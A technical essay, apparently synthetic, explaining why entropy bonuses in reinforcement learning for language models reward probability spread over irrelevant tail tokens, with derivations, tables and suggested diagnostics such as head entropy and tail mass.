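# Why full-vocabulary token entropy rewards probability on irrelevant tail tokens

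## Token entropy and the entropy bonus

An entropy bonus is a term in the training objective of a reinforcement learning system that rises when the system spreads its choices over more options. It is meant to keep the system trying different actions instead of settling early on one. Researchers have used it since the early 1990s, mostly for games and simulated robots, and some now use it to train large language models, where it works less well. A language model selects each piece of text from more than 100,000 candidates, nearly all of which would make no sense at any given point. Scattering a little probability over these senseless candidates can raise the bonus as much as a real choice between two good continuations.

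### How a language model picks a token

A language model reads and writes text in units called tokens. *Key Concepts*, in the documentation for the Qwen family of open models, describes them as words, parts of words or single characters, plus control tokens that serve a function rather than represent ordinary text. The full set of tokens is the model's vocabulary.

At each position the model computes a raw score, the logit $z_v$, for every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

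$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

The exponential of any finite logit is positive, so the softmax gives every token some probability, even tokens that would be absurd in context. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities and appends it to the text, and the model computes new logits for the next position. Dividing the logits by a temperature before the softmax makes the draw more predictable if the temperature is below 1 and more random if it is above 1.

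The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes text generation as a sequence of decisions. The state at each step is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token. Generation stops when the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. Only the sampling of each token is random, since appending it to the text is deterministic. The policy is the model, treated as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next token.

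Current open models have large vocabularies. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 128K tokens, the model card for Moonshot's *Kimi K3* reports 160K, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports 201,088. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* card lists 262K for every size of Gemma 4. Qwen lists 248,320 for Qwen3.8 27B, including some padding rows; *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) puts the number in use at 248,077. Several of the experiments on entropy bonuses used models from the older Qwen2.5 family. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) counts 151,643 regular tokens and 22 control tokens for that family, so 150,000 is a realistic figure for worked examples.

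### Entropy at one position

Token entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are at a single position:

$$H = -\sum_{v} p_v \ln p_v$$

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and the entropy is in nats because the logarithm is natural. If a model had only three tokens, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, they would contribute 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23 nats, for an entropy of 0.80. Raising $e$ to that power gives 2.2, so the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 2.2 tokens. The token with probability 0.1 contributes nearly as much as the token with probability 0.7 because each probability is weighted by $-\ln p$, which grows as $p$ shrinks.

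Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability. It is highest when all tokens are equally likely, where it equals $\ln V$ for a vocabulary of $V$ tokens. This maximum is 1.10 nats for three tokens and about 11.9 for 150,000. The logarithm grows so slowly that the exact vocabulary size hardly matters. Gemma 4's vocabulary is twice as large as DeepSeek-V4's, but its maximum is about 12.5 nats, compared with about 11.8 for DeepSeek-V4.

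An even choice between two good tokens has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and an even choice among ten has 2.3, so most of the scale lies above what sensible writing needs. In ordinary model output, entropy is near the bottom of the scale at most positions. In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that only a small fraction of positions in mathematical solutions had high entropy, often at words such as "To", "Once" and "Then" that set the direction of the next step. Most of the other tokens only filled out sentences, and the model predicted them with fairly high confidence.

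### Training on answers that a program can check

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program grades each response. For mathematics, it compares the final answer with the known one and gives 1 or 0; for code, it may run a set of tests. The grade applies to the whole response, so it doesn't show which of several thousand tokens made the answer right or wrong.

Training starts by sampling complete responses, called rollouts, from the current policy. A policy-gradient method then adjusts the model's parameters so that tokens from good rollouts become more probable and tokens from bad ones less so. In its basic form the update follows

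$$g = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t A_t \, \nabla \ln \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

where $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy gave to the sampled token $a_t$ after the text $s_t$. The advantage $A_t$ states how much better than average the outcome was. Its sign decides whether the sampled token gains or loses probability, and its size decides by how much.

Older methods trained a second network to estimate the average. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), now a common choice for language models, does without one. It samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt and compares them with each other:

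$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

If two of eight rollouts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage, including tokens that had no effect on the result. If all eight rollouts are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the reward has no effect on that prompt. Jiang and colleagues train with a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which changes the sizes of the advantages but not their signs.

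GRPO also limits how much one round of updates can change a token's probability. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives the default limits on the ratio of new to old probability as 0.8 and 1.2. A token at 50% in a good rollout can therefore rise to about 60% before GRPO stops raising it, while a token at 1% can rise only to about 1.2%.

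### Entropy collapse and the bonus

Without intervention, this kind of training tends to lower entropy. Tokens the model already favours appear most often in its rollouts, so they receive most of the reinforcement when the rollouts succeed. Jin and colleagues showed, by derivation and by experiment, that tokens with positive advantages are the main cause of this drop. As training continues, entropy falls towards zero, a process called entropy collapse, and the responses to a prompt become nearly identical.

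Entropy matters because the method learns from differences between rollouts. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (Shen, 2025) shows that, for a softmax policy, the gradient of the expected reward is at most twice the policy's entropy summed over the response. A policy with no entropy therefore gets no learning signal, whether or not it has found the best answers. Jin and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, rose sharply and then levelled off as entropy collapsed, while a run that held entropy near its starting value reached a higher final accuracy. They also found that the collapsed models were overconfident, with less difference between the probabilities they assigned to correct and incorrect responses.

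However, researchers value entropy as an easily computed proxy for a varied set of plausible attempts, not for its own sake. Across the same group's training runs, the rank correlation between entropy and average accuracy was 0.42 on AIME 2024, 0.05 on AIME 2025 and −0.89 on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark outside the training subject.

The entropy bonus is the most direct way to act on the stand-in. If $J$ is the ordinary objective, built from rewards and advantages, training with the bonus maximises

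$$J + \beta \cdot \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H_t$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in the rollout, $H_t$ the token entropy at position $t$, and $\beta$ a coefficient that the developer sets. The coefficient is usually small. In the experiments of Jiang and colleagues 0.001 was tolerable, at which one additional nat of average entropy adds a thousandth of a point to the objective. But the term applies at every position of every rollout, whatever the grader finds. Jin and colleagues call a suitable value hard to pick: a small coefficient has no effect, and a large one makes entropy climb quickly, in the worst case into an entropy explosion with incoherent output.

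### Where the bonus comes from

Shen traces the entropy bonus to a 1991 paper by Ronald Williams and Jing Peng. It later became standard in policy-gradient methods, including A3C (2016), which trains many copies of an agent in parallel; Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO (2017), from which GRPO descends; and soft actor-critic (2018), which makes entropy part of the goal. It often brought large gains on games and robotics tasks. The argument for it, which also applies to language models, was that a method that reinforces only what it has sampled can settle on a mediocre action before trying the best one.

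Those tasks offered far fewer options. In the simulated-robot benchmarks Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah, an agent sets between three and six continuous numbers at each step, for at most about a thousand steps, according to Jiang and colleagues. Shen says that classic control problems and games typically have hundreds of actions. Randomness probably also has a different effect in those tasks. A slightly noisier joint movement is still much like the intended one, so randomness in a robot's actions mostly produces variations on a sensible behaviour. Tokens don't vary gradually in this way, and a random draw from the vocabulary is most likely a fragment from another language or a scrap of code.

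Shen notes that the main algorithms for language models leave out the entropy bonus, although it is customary in robotics. Yang and colleagues report strong results both with and without it.

### Entropy as closeness to the uniform distribution

A short calculation shows what the bonus asks for. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another; it is zero when they are the same and positive otherwise. Let $u$ be the uniform distribution, which gives every token the probability $1/V$. The divergence of the policy from it is

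$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, u) = \sum_v p_v \ln \frac{p_v}{1/V} = \ln V + \sum_v p_v \ln p_v = \ln V - H$$

Since $\ln V$ is constant, raising $H$ lowers the divergence from the uniform distribution by the same amount, so maximising entropy minimises that divergence. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the bonus is largest when the policy gives each token a probability of 0.00067% at every position, regardless of the prompt.

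Entropy also doesn't depend on what tokens mean. If a correct answer and a gibberish token swap probabilities, the entropy stays the same. The bonus therefore applies equally to every vocabulary entry, including some that are very poor candidates. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* found 256 single-byte tokens, many of them only pieces of a character, in each of the three vocabularies it covers. One of these vocabularies, MiniCPM5-2B's, also has 478 reserved symbols marked as unused.

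Shen derived an upper bound on how far a policy falls short of the best possible reward when training with the bonus has nearly stalled. One term in the bound comes from the bonus alone. If $k$ tokens are equally good at each of $T$ positions, that term is $\lambda T \ln(V/k)$, where $V$ is the vocabulary size and $\lambda$ is the coefficient on entropy summed (not averaged) over the response. With two good options, the logarithm is 2.3 for a game with 20 actions and 11.2 for a vocabulary of 150,000, only about five times as large, but the term also grows in proportion to the length of the response. Because this is an upper bound, actual losses may be much smaller. In Shen's toy problem with 100,000 actions, the bonus helped when ten or fifteen actions were optimal and gave no gain when five or fewer were. The scarcity of good actions seems to matter at least as much as the total number of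 actions.

### Head and tail

We can divide the vocabulary at each position into a head and a tail. The head is the few tokens that could sensibly come next, such as "So", "Then" or "Since" at the start of a new line in a proof. The tail is all the other tokens, well over 100,000 of them, each with a very small probability. Their total probability is the tail mass, $\varepsilon$.

Nobody can list the head exactly, so practitioners approximate it by probability. They usually use the nucleus, the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen share $p$, and sampling only from this set is called top-p sampling. For Qwen3.8 in its reasoning mode, Qwen recommends $p = 0.95$ and no more than the 20 most likely tokens. Google DeepMind recommends 0.95 and 64 for Gemma 4. Both settings discard nearly the whole vocabulary at every step. Moonshot, however, evaluated Kimi K3 with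 $p = 0.95$ on single-step tasks but without a top-p cutoff on agentic ones.

A low-probability token is not necessarily irrelevant, however. The case for an entropy bonus rests on tokens that are rare but good, which a policy seldom samples and so has few chances to reinforce. Jin and colleagues found that raising GRPO's upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28, which lets rare tokens from successful rollouts gain more probability per update, was enough to prevent entropy collapse. Shen argues that the least likely tokens are rarely the best ones, because the model has already learned from a great deal of text before reinforcement learning begins. That is reasonable for most of the tail, but it is least safe on problems the model cannot yet solve, where its ranking of the next steps may be wrong and exploration would help most. A "Suppose" with a probability of 0.1% may begin the only line of argument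 that works, but it adds 0.0069 nats to the entropy, the same as a stray syllable with that probability.

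## How a small leak into the tail looks like a real choice

Token entropy reduces a distribution over the whole vocabulary to one number, and very different distributions can have the same entropy. Splitting the entropy sum into head and tail terms shows how much each group adds.

### Splitting entropy into head and tail

Let the tail hold a total probability of $\varepsilon$, so that the head holds $1-\varepsilon$. Each head token then has probability $(1-\varepsilon)q_v$, where the $q_v$ are the head's probabilities rescaled to sum to one. Each tail token has probability $\varepsilon r_v$, with the $r_v$ rescaled in the same way. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the head tokens together contribute

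$$-\sum_{v \in \text{head}} (1-\varepsilon)q_v\left[\ln(1-\varepsilon) + \ln q_v\right] = -(1-\varepsilon)\ln(1-\varepsilon) + (1-\varepsilon)H_{\text{head}}$$

and the tail tokens contribute $-\varepsilon\ln\varepsilon + \varepsilon H_{\text{tail}}$ by the same steps. Adding the two gives

$$H = h(\varepsilon) + (1-\varepsilon)H_{\text{head}} + \varepsilon H_{\text{tail}}$$

where $h(\varepsilon) = -\varepsilon\ln\varepsilon - (1-\varepsilon)\ln(1-\varepsilon)$ is the entropy of a two-way split, the uncertainty over whether the next token comes from the head or the tail. It never exceeds 0.69 nats. Head entropy is also small, at most 2.3 nats for ten sensible tokens. Tail entropy can reach 11.9 nats with a vocabulary of 150,000, so it matters even when its weight $\varepsilon$ is only a few percent.

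To find what the bonus pays for a leak, we can differentiate with respect to $\varepsilon$ while holding the shapes of the head and the tail fixed:

$$\frac{dH}{d\varepsilon} = \ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon} + H_{\text{tail}} - H_{\text{head}}$$

Suppose there is one sensible token, so that $H_{\text{head}} = 0$, and the tail is uniform and already holds 1%. Moving probability to the tail then raises entropy by 4.6 + 11.9 = 16.5 nats per unit of probability, or about 0.17 nats for one more percentage point. If a second sensible token held that 1% instead, moving another point to it would add only 0.05 nats. Entropy would also stop rising once the two sensible tokens reached 50% each, whereas moving probability to the tail raises entropy until the tail holds all but one part in 150,001. Even when the head contains a real choice between two equally good tokens, the gain from the tail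 at 1% falls only from 16.5 to 15.8 nats per unit of probability.

*Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (2026) makes the same point token by token. In the entropy gradient, the change in each token's probability is multiplied by $-(1+\ln p)$, which grows as $p$ shrinks. This factor is about 14 for a token with a probability of three in ten million and about −1 for a token at 96%, so moving probability from the second to the first raises entropy by about 15 nats per unit of probability moved. The paper also notes that at most $1/\delta$ tokens can have a probability of $\delta$ or more, so in a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, at least 149,000 must be below 0.1% at every position. However, this gradient is with respect to probabilities, while training adjusts logits, and a token's small probability also shrinks the gradient on its logit.

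### An even choice and a 4.3% leak

When "So" and "Then" would both be good next tokens and each has a probability of 50%, the entropy is $\ln 2$, or 0.693 nats, and all of it is head entropy.

In the middle of a long word, where only one token makes sense, a model might give that token 95.7% and spread the other 4.3% evenly over 150,000 tokens, about three in ten million each. Head entropy is zero. The split between head and tail contributes 0.18 nats, and the tail contributes 0.043 × 11.9, or 0.51 nats. The total is again 0.69 nats.

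The entropy bonus is the same for both positions. In the first, every draw continues the text sensibly, and the rollouts explore two routes. In the second, there is nothing to explore, and about one draw in 23 produces a token that doesn't belong. If the 4.3% had all gone to a single other token, the entropy would have been only 0.18 nats. Nearly three quarters of the total comes from spreading the leak over many irrelevant tokens.

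### How uneven real tails are

A uniform tail gives the most entropy for a given leak. An uneven tail can be summarized by its effective size, $e^{H_{\text{tail}}}$, which is the number of equally likely tokens that would have the same entropy. Cutting the effective size by a factor of 150, to 1,000, lowers tail entropy from 11.9 to 6.9 nats. The leak needed to match the entropy of an even two-way choice then rises by only half, from 4.3% to 6.5%.

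Models have tails because language contains many rare words and phrases. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) explains that a model that fits such data must give some probability to a large number of rare tokens. Two groups have measured the shape of these tails, and their results differ.

*Top-nσ* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) plots the logits of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct on algebra questions. The great majority follow a bell curve, and a few tokens stand far above it. The softmax exponentiates the logits, so a bell curve of logits becomes a log-normal distribution of probabilities. The paper states that this tail is not uniform, although earlier work had assumed it was. For $N$ tokens whose logits have standard deviation $\sigma$, the entropy of such a tail is close to $\ln N - \sigma^2/2$. With the paper's typical value of $\sigma = 1.9$, that is 1.8 nats below the maximum,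 so the tail of a 150,000-token vocabulary has the same entropy as a uniform distribution over about 25,000 tokens.

*A Model-Driven Lossless Compression Algorithm Resistant to Mismatch* (2026) reports a steeper tail across more than 100,000 next-token distributions from Llama 3.1, with random Wikipedia articles as context. From the sixth most likely token to roughly the 100,000th, probability fell with rank as a power law with an exponent of about 1.8. If the tail starts at rank 6, that exponent implies that the tail's effective size is only about 65 tokens.

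| Shape of the tail | Effective size | Leak that matches an even two-way choice |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform over 150,000 tokens | 150,000 | 4.3% |
| Log-normal, σ = 1.9 | about 25,000 | 4.9% |
| Uniform over 1,000 tokens | 1,000 | 6.5% |
| Power law from rank 6, exponent 1.8 | about 65 | 9.2% |

Part of the disagreement probably comes from where the tail begins. Ordinary prose often allows dozens of sensible next words, so ranks 6 to 100 in a Wikipedia article may include many plausible tokens. If the same power law starts at rank 101, the tail's effective size is about 1,100. The required leak is below 10% in all these cases, so the argument doesn't depend on probability being spread evenly across the tail.

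The bonus also rewards flattening an uneven tail. Flattening a 5% tail from an effective size of 65 tokens to the full 150,000 adds 0.39 nats without changing the total leak. This may well happen in practice. Jiang and colleagues plotted the probabilities for the first token of a response after training with an ordinary bonus and found them nearly uniform, with many meaningless tokens ranked near the top.

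The measurements also suggest that a small change in the logits is enough to produce a leak of this size. Tang and colleagues found the highest logit at least ten standard deviations above the mean. At ten standard deviations, with $\sigma = 1.9$ and 150,000 tokens, a log-normal tail holds about 0.5% of the probability, and the entropy is 0.08 nats. If that gap of 19 logits narrows by 2.3, the odds of drawing from the tail grow tenfold and the entropy rises to 0.69 nats.

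### Other measures, and what to log

Several other statistics can distinguish an even choice from a leak. Collision entropy is $-\ln\sum_v p_v^2$, where the sum is the chance that two independent draws give the same token. Squaring makes tiny probabilities negligible, so the tail adds almost nothing to the sum. Min-entropy, $-\ln \max_v p_v$, uses only the probability of the most likely token. The table applies these statistics to the two main examples and the variant with a 1,000-token tail, with only the sensible tokens counted as the head.

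| Measure | Two tokens at 50% | 95.7%, and 4.3% over 150,000 | 93.5%, and 6.5% over 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy (nats) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Nucleus size at p = 0.95 | 2 | 1 | 232 |
| Collision entropy (nats) | 0.69 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Min-entropy (nats) | 0.69 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Head entropy (nats) | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| Tail mass | 0% | 4.3% | 6.5% |

In the 4.3% example, the nucleus correctly contains one token only because that token's 95.7% probability exceeds the 95% threshold. In the third column, the top token falls 1.5 points short of the threshold, and 231 irrelevant tokens fill the gap. If the uniform leak over 150,000 tokens grew to 6%, the nucleus would jump from one token to about 25,000. A sudden rise in average nucleus size may therefore mean either more real choices or a leak that has just passed 5%.

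Collision entropy and min-entropy need no threshold, but they have other flaws. Min-entropy is 0.69 nats both when two good tokens have 50% each and when one good token has 50% and the other half is scattered over the vocabulary. Collision entropy is higher in the scattered case (1.39 nats), so, like full-vocabulary entropy, it rises when a leak is very large.

Head entropy and tail mass are therefore the most useful pair to log next to token entropy during a training run. They show which term of the decomposition has changed. The head needs a definition that doesn't depend on cumulative probability, for the same reason that nucleus size fails. One option is the min-p rule, which keeps only tokens with at least a fixed fraction of the top token's probability. With a fraction of one tenth, it gives the right head in all three columns. It will still assign some rare but good tokens to the tail,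 so changes in tail mass during a run are more informative than its absolute level. Collision entropy is a reasonable third statistic because it has no parameter to set.

Averaging entropy over a whole response can hide the problem. If the model was certain at half of all positions and then leaks 1% of its probability uniformly into the tail at each of them, average token entropy rises by about 0.09 nats. Turning one certain position in eight into an even two-way choice would raise it by the same amount. A developer who watches only the average might mistake the leak for real choices and conclude that the bonus was working.

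### Where high entropy does mark a choice

In a model with little leakage, token entropy is a fairly good guide to real decisions. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence. The researchers had Qwen3-8B solve problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions and recorded the entropy at more than a million positions. Just over half of the positions had an entropy below 0.01 nats, and only 20% were above 0.672, which is slightly less than the entropy of an even two-way choice. Average entropy was highest for words that steer the argument, such as "however" and "suppose", and lowest mostly for word endings, fragments of code and parts of mathematical expressions.

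These figures also put an upper bound on the leak in an ordinary model. For entropy to be below 0.01 nats, all tokens except the most likely one must together hold less than about 0.13% of the probability. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) uses 3% as an illustrative tail mass, but at half of the positions in this sample, the tail held at most a twentieth of that. A new leak would therefore change the distribution most at the low-entropy positions.

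To test whether the high-entropy positions matter, Wang and colleagues varied the sampling temperature separately above and below the 0.672 entropy threshold. Raising the temperature at the high-entropy positions, which they call forks, gave much better scores than raising it at the other positions, where it could produce nonsense. Lowering it at the forks did more harm than lowering it elsewhere.

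They then trained models with GRPO-style updates, using only the 20% of positions with the highest entropy in each batch. Compared with training on every position, this raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 55.8% to 63.5% on AIME 2024 and from 45.6% to 56.7% on AIME 2025. The 14B model gained about 5 points on each test and the 8B model only about 1, so the benefit may depend on model size. Training on only the other 80% of positions gave much worse results.

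These runs had no entropy bonus, and the pattern of forks was stable. In a separate run with the 14B model and updates from all positions, about 87% of the highest-entropy positions at the end of training were the same as in the base model. A bonus could undermine the method by making positions that offer no choice count as forks. A position with one sensible token would cross the 0.672 threshold if 4.2% of its probability leaked uniformly into the tail. Wang and colleagues advise against a uniform bonus because it also raises entropy at the many positions where the model should be certain. They prefer a higher upper clipping limit, which in their experiments mostly affected positions that already had high entropy.

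### Variety in wording and variety in strategy

High entropy among sensible tokens doesn't always reflect a choice that matters to the solution, since "So" and "Then" may begin the same argument. In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate changes of strategy from changes of wording. They took phrases of three to five tokens from correct solutions, grouped those with similar meanings, and kept the groups that appeared in the most solutions. This gave them a list of planning phrases such as "let's try a different approach". They define semantic entropy as the entropy of how often the model uses each phrase on the list.

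Most tokens in these planning phrases had high token entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens belonged to such a phrase. The others were often variations in wording or calculation. This doesn't contradict the 80/20 results, which compare the top fifth of positions with the rest and can hold even if not every high-entropy position is a strategic decision.

The same group added a token-entropy bonus to GRPO for Qwen2.5-7B. Token entropy rose and responses grew much longer, but accuracy stagnated. On MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, the model with the bonus scored 57.4%, against 77.6% for plain GRPO. This result alone probably overstates the harm, because the two models differed by less than 4 points on each of the other five benchmarks, and the bonus model was ahead on one. The group's own method, which gives extra credit to planning tokens, raised semantic entropy and scored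 80.2% on MATH500.

Semantic entropy mostly avoids counting irrelevant tokens, such as stray syllables, because they are not on its list of planning phrases. The measure depends on that list, though removing 30% of the phrases at random did not change the trends. It also doesn't distinguish a good plan from a bad one.

*From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes counting candidate tokens directly. It defines the rollout branching factor as the number of tokens in the top 95% of the probability, which is the same as the nucleus size. The paper compares models descended from Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 60 AIME problems. Models trained to imitate worked solutions had clearly higher branching factors than the base model, but one that had also gone through reinforcement learning did not. The count ignores a leak into the tail only if the leak stays below 5%.

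Deng and colleagues also looked at which tokens lost the most entropy early in a GRPO run. These included "whim", "flirt", "Dead" and a Java annotation, none of which belongs in a mathematics solution. Meanwhile, digits, operators and other mathematical symbols became more frequent, and fewer responses contained garbled text or mixed languages. Some of the early fall in token entropy therefore comes from removing irrelevant tokens, and a bonus that counteracts the fall would also hinder this improvement.

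### Plausible tokens that lead to wrong answers

Token entropy has a second fault that better treatment of the tail can't fix. Head entropy removes the credit for irrelevant tokens, but it still gives full credit for plausible tokens that lead to a wrong answer. Suppose that at some point in a trigonometry problem, the model gives "sin" and "cos" 50% each, and only "sin" leads to the right answer. Both tokens are plausible and belong in the head, so token entropy and head entropy are each 0.69 nats, the same as if both tokens led to the right answer.

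Measuring this second fault requires knowing how the responses ended. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, split entropy by outcome. For complete responses, their formula has the same form as the decomposition into head and tail:

$$H(Y) = h(p_+) + p_+ H(Y \mid \text{correct}) + (1-p_+) H(Y \mid \text{wrong})$$

Here $Y$ is the whole response and $p_+$ is the probability that its final answer is correct. The average token entropy that training software logs splits more simply, into $p_+$ times the average for correct responses plus $(1-p_+)$ times the average for wrong ones. It can therefore fall as accuracy rises, without any loss of variety within either group. If correct responses average 0.3 nats and wrong ones 0.5, raising accuracy from 20% to 80% lowers the overall average from 0.46 to 0.34.

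The group trained Qwen2.5-3B and 7B with six reinforcement learning methods and compared correct and wrong responses to the same questions. Wrong responses had higher token entropy in all 12 final models, and the confidence interval ruled out equal entropy in 10. The training rollouts came from the 0.95 nucleus, which excludes most of the tail, so stray tokens are probably not the main reason for the difference. The comparison doesn't establish cause, since a response that has already gone wrong may leave the model less sure how to continue. It also covers only 40 to 57 questions per model and one training run per method.

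Total entropy was a poor guide to accuracy in these runs. GTPO drove token entropy almost to zero early on, but its 7B model still scored 71.0% on MATH500 when it always chose the most likely token, close to GRPO's 71.8%. The loss of variety showed up with 64 attempts per problem, when the GTPO model solved 89.6% and the GRPO model 93.0%. Across methods, models that kept more distinct correct strategies tended to solve more problems in 64 attempts, although Yu and colleagues call that link exploratory because it rests on five or six models at each size. After one run broke down completely, they also recommended reading entropy together with response length, how responses end and how much rewards vary within a group, all of which are easy to log.

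Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, turn the outcome split into a training target. Their effective entropy sums only over complete responses that the grader accepts:

$$H_{\text{eff}} = -\sum_{o} r(o)\,\pi(o)\ln\pi(o)$$

where $r(o)$ is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. If $Z$ is the total probability of a correct response, this equals $Z$ times the entropy among correct responses, minus $Z \ln Z$. The last term is at most 0.37 nats, while the entropy of a long response can be hundreds. Effective entropy is thus roughly accuracy multiplied by variety, and a rise in accuracy from 40% to 50% increases it by a quarter even if the correct responses are no more varied than before.

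Fu and colleagues' method, VEPO, adds this quantity to the GRPO objective. In practice, every correct rollout gets an extra push, which is stronger for less probable rollouts, while wrong rollouts get only the ordinary update. They trained two distilled DeepSeek-R1 models on mathematics problems and averaged accuracy over six benchmarks.

| Method | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 48.4% | 58.9% |
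| GRPO with ordinary entropy bonus | 48.7% | 59.2% |
| GRPO with extra push equal for all correct rollouts | 49.2% | 59.9% |
| VEPO | 50.6% | 61.1% |

Repeating the GRPO and VEPO runs with three random seeds gave gains between 1.9 and 2.4 points each time. The control in the third row shows that some of VEPO's gain comes from reinforcing correct answers more strongly, but more than half depends on favouring improbable correct answers. The ordinary bonus, at a coefficient of 0.001, barely changed accuracy. It raised token entropy, and late in training it could reduce the share of total entropy from correct responses.

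Because higher accuracy alone can raise effective entropy, Fu and colleagues tested variety separately. They took 441 MATH500 problems that both 7B models had solved at least eight times, drew eight correct solutions per model for each problem, and grouped the solutions by strategy. GRPO averaged 2.31 strategies per problem and VEPO averaged 2.68, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.50 for the difference. This is direct evidence that VEPO's correct reasoning is more varied, though only on problems that both models could solve fairly reliably.

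Effective entropy addresses the second fault better than the first. The grader checks only the final answer, so a correct response with a few stray tokens counts as valid, and the stray tokens make it look like a new solution. Effective entropy also requires correct rollouts. Early in training, 7% of the 1.5B model's groups of eight had no correct rollouts, so VEPO gave no extra incentive to explore on those problems, where exploration was most necessary.

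## When the entropy gradient favours the tail

Moving probability into the tail raises entropy far more than moving the same amount to a second sensible token. But training changes probabilities indirectly, by changing the model's parameters and through them the logits. Whether an entropy bonus increases the tail's probability therefore depends on how entropy responds to small changes in the logits and parameters.

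### The gradient on a single logit

Raising the logit of one token $v$ increases that token's probability and lowers every other probability in proportion to its size:

$$\frac{\partial p_u}{\partial z_v} = p_u(\delta_{uv} - p_v)$$

where $\delta_{uv}$ is 1 if $u$ and $v$ are the same token and 0 otherwise. Entropy changes by $-(1+\ln p_u)$ per unit of $p_u$. Multiplying the two and summing over all tokens $u$ gives

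$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_v} = -p_v(1+\ln p_v) + p_v\sum_u p_u(1+\ln p_u) = p_v(-\ln p_v - H)$$

Here $-\ln p_v$ is the token's surprisal, and entropy is the average surprisal. *STARE* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) states this formula as a lemma, and *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) derives it in vector form. The bonus raises the logits of tokens with above-average surprisal and lowers the logits of tokens with below-average surprisal, by an amount proportional to each token's own probability.

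Suppose the top token has a probability of 90%, one plausible alternative has 9%, and the remaining 1% is spread evenly over 150,000 tail tokens. The entropy is 0.48 nats, so the dividing line is at $e^{-0.48}$, or 62%. The gradient lowers the top token's logit and raises all the others. It is 0.174 for the alternative but only about 0.000001 for a single tail token, because the tail token's surplus of 16 nats is multiplied by a probability of seven in a hundred million.

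At a given entropy, the push is largest for a token with probability $e^{-(1+H)}$, which is 23% in this example. The entropy gradient on individual tokens is therefore strongest for plausible alternatives, even though the gain per unit of probability is largest for tail tokens.

*Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* argues against the bonus in terms of probabilities, so this difference affects its argument. The paper sums the factor $|1+\ln p|$ over all tokens below a threshold $\delta$ and calls the result Total Tail Instability. It proves that the sum is at least $(V-1/\delta)\,|1+\ln\delta|$, which grows with the vocabulary. In the example above, the sum over the tail is about 2.3 million. But this sum leaves out the factor $p_v$. With it included, the gradients on all 150,000 tail logits add up to only 0.16. The paper describes the sum as a diagnostic in probability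 space and concedes that a tail token's probability generally responds little to a change in the parameters.

It also reports that in Qwen2.5-7B, an average of fewer than five of the 152,064 tokens have a probability above one in a million. The remaining tokens could still hold about 15% of the probability in total if each were just below that threshold.

### Moving the whole tail together

A sum of 0.16 is small next to 2.3 million, but it is nearly as large as the rival's 0.174. If something raises all the tail logits by the same small amount, their individual effects on entropy add up. For an even tail of $N$ tokens, the total is

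$$\sum_{v \in \text{tail}} p_v(-\ln p_v - H) = \varepsilon\left(\ln\frac{N}{\varepsilon} - H\right)$$

For an uneven tail, $H_{\text{tail}}$ replaces $\ln N$. The tail's pull is the entropy gained per unit increase in all its logits, and the rival's pull is the same quantity for its single logit. In the table, the top token stays at 90%, and the rival and the tail share the other 10%.

| Tail mass | Rival's probability | Entropy (nats) | Rival's pull | Tail's pull |
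|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 9.99% | 0.33 | 0.197 | 0.002 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.48 | 0.174 | 0.160 |
| 2% | 8% | 0.61 | 0.153 | 0.304 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.99 | 0.100 | 0.696 |

At a tail mass of 0.01%, the rival's pull is 95 times the tail's. The two are equal at about 1.1%, and at 2% the tail's pull is twice the rival's. These values are calculated for an idealised tail, not measured. A steeper tail, with an effective size of 65 tokens, would raise the crossover only to about 2.2%.

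The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so lowering the two head logits by 0.1 has exactly the same effect as raising all 150,000 tail logits by 0.1. The tail can therefore gain probability without any tail logit changing. Even if each logit were a separate parameter, gradient ascent on entropy would increase the tail mass by lowering the top token's logit.

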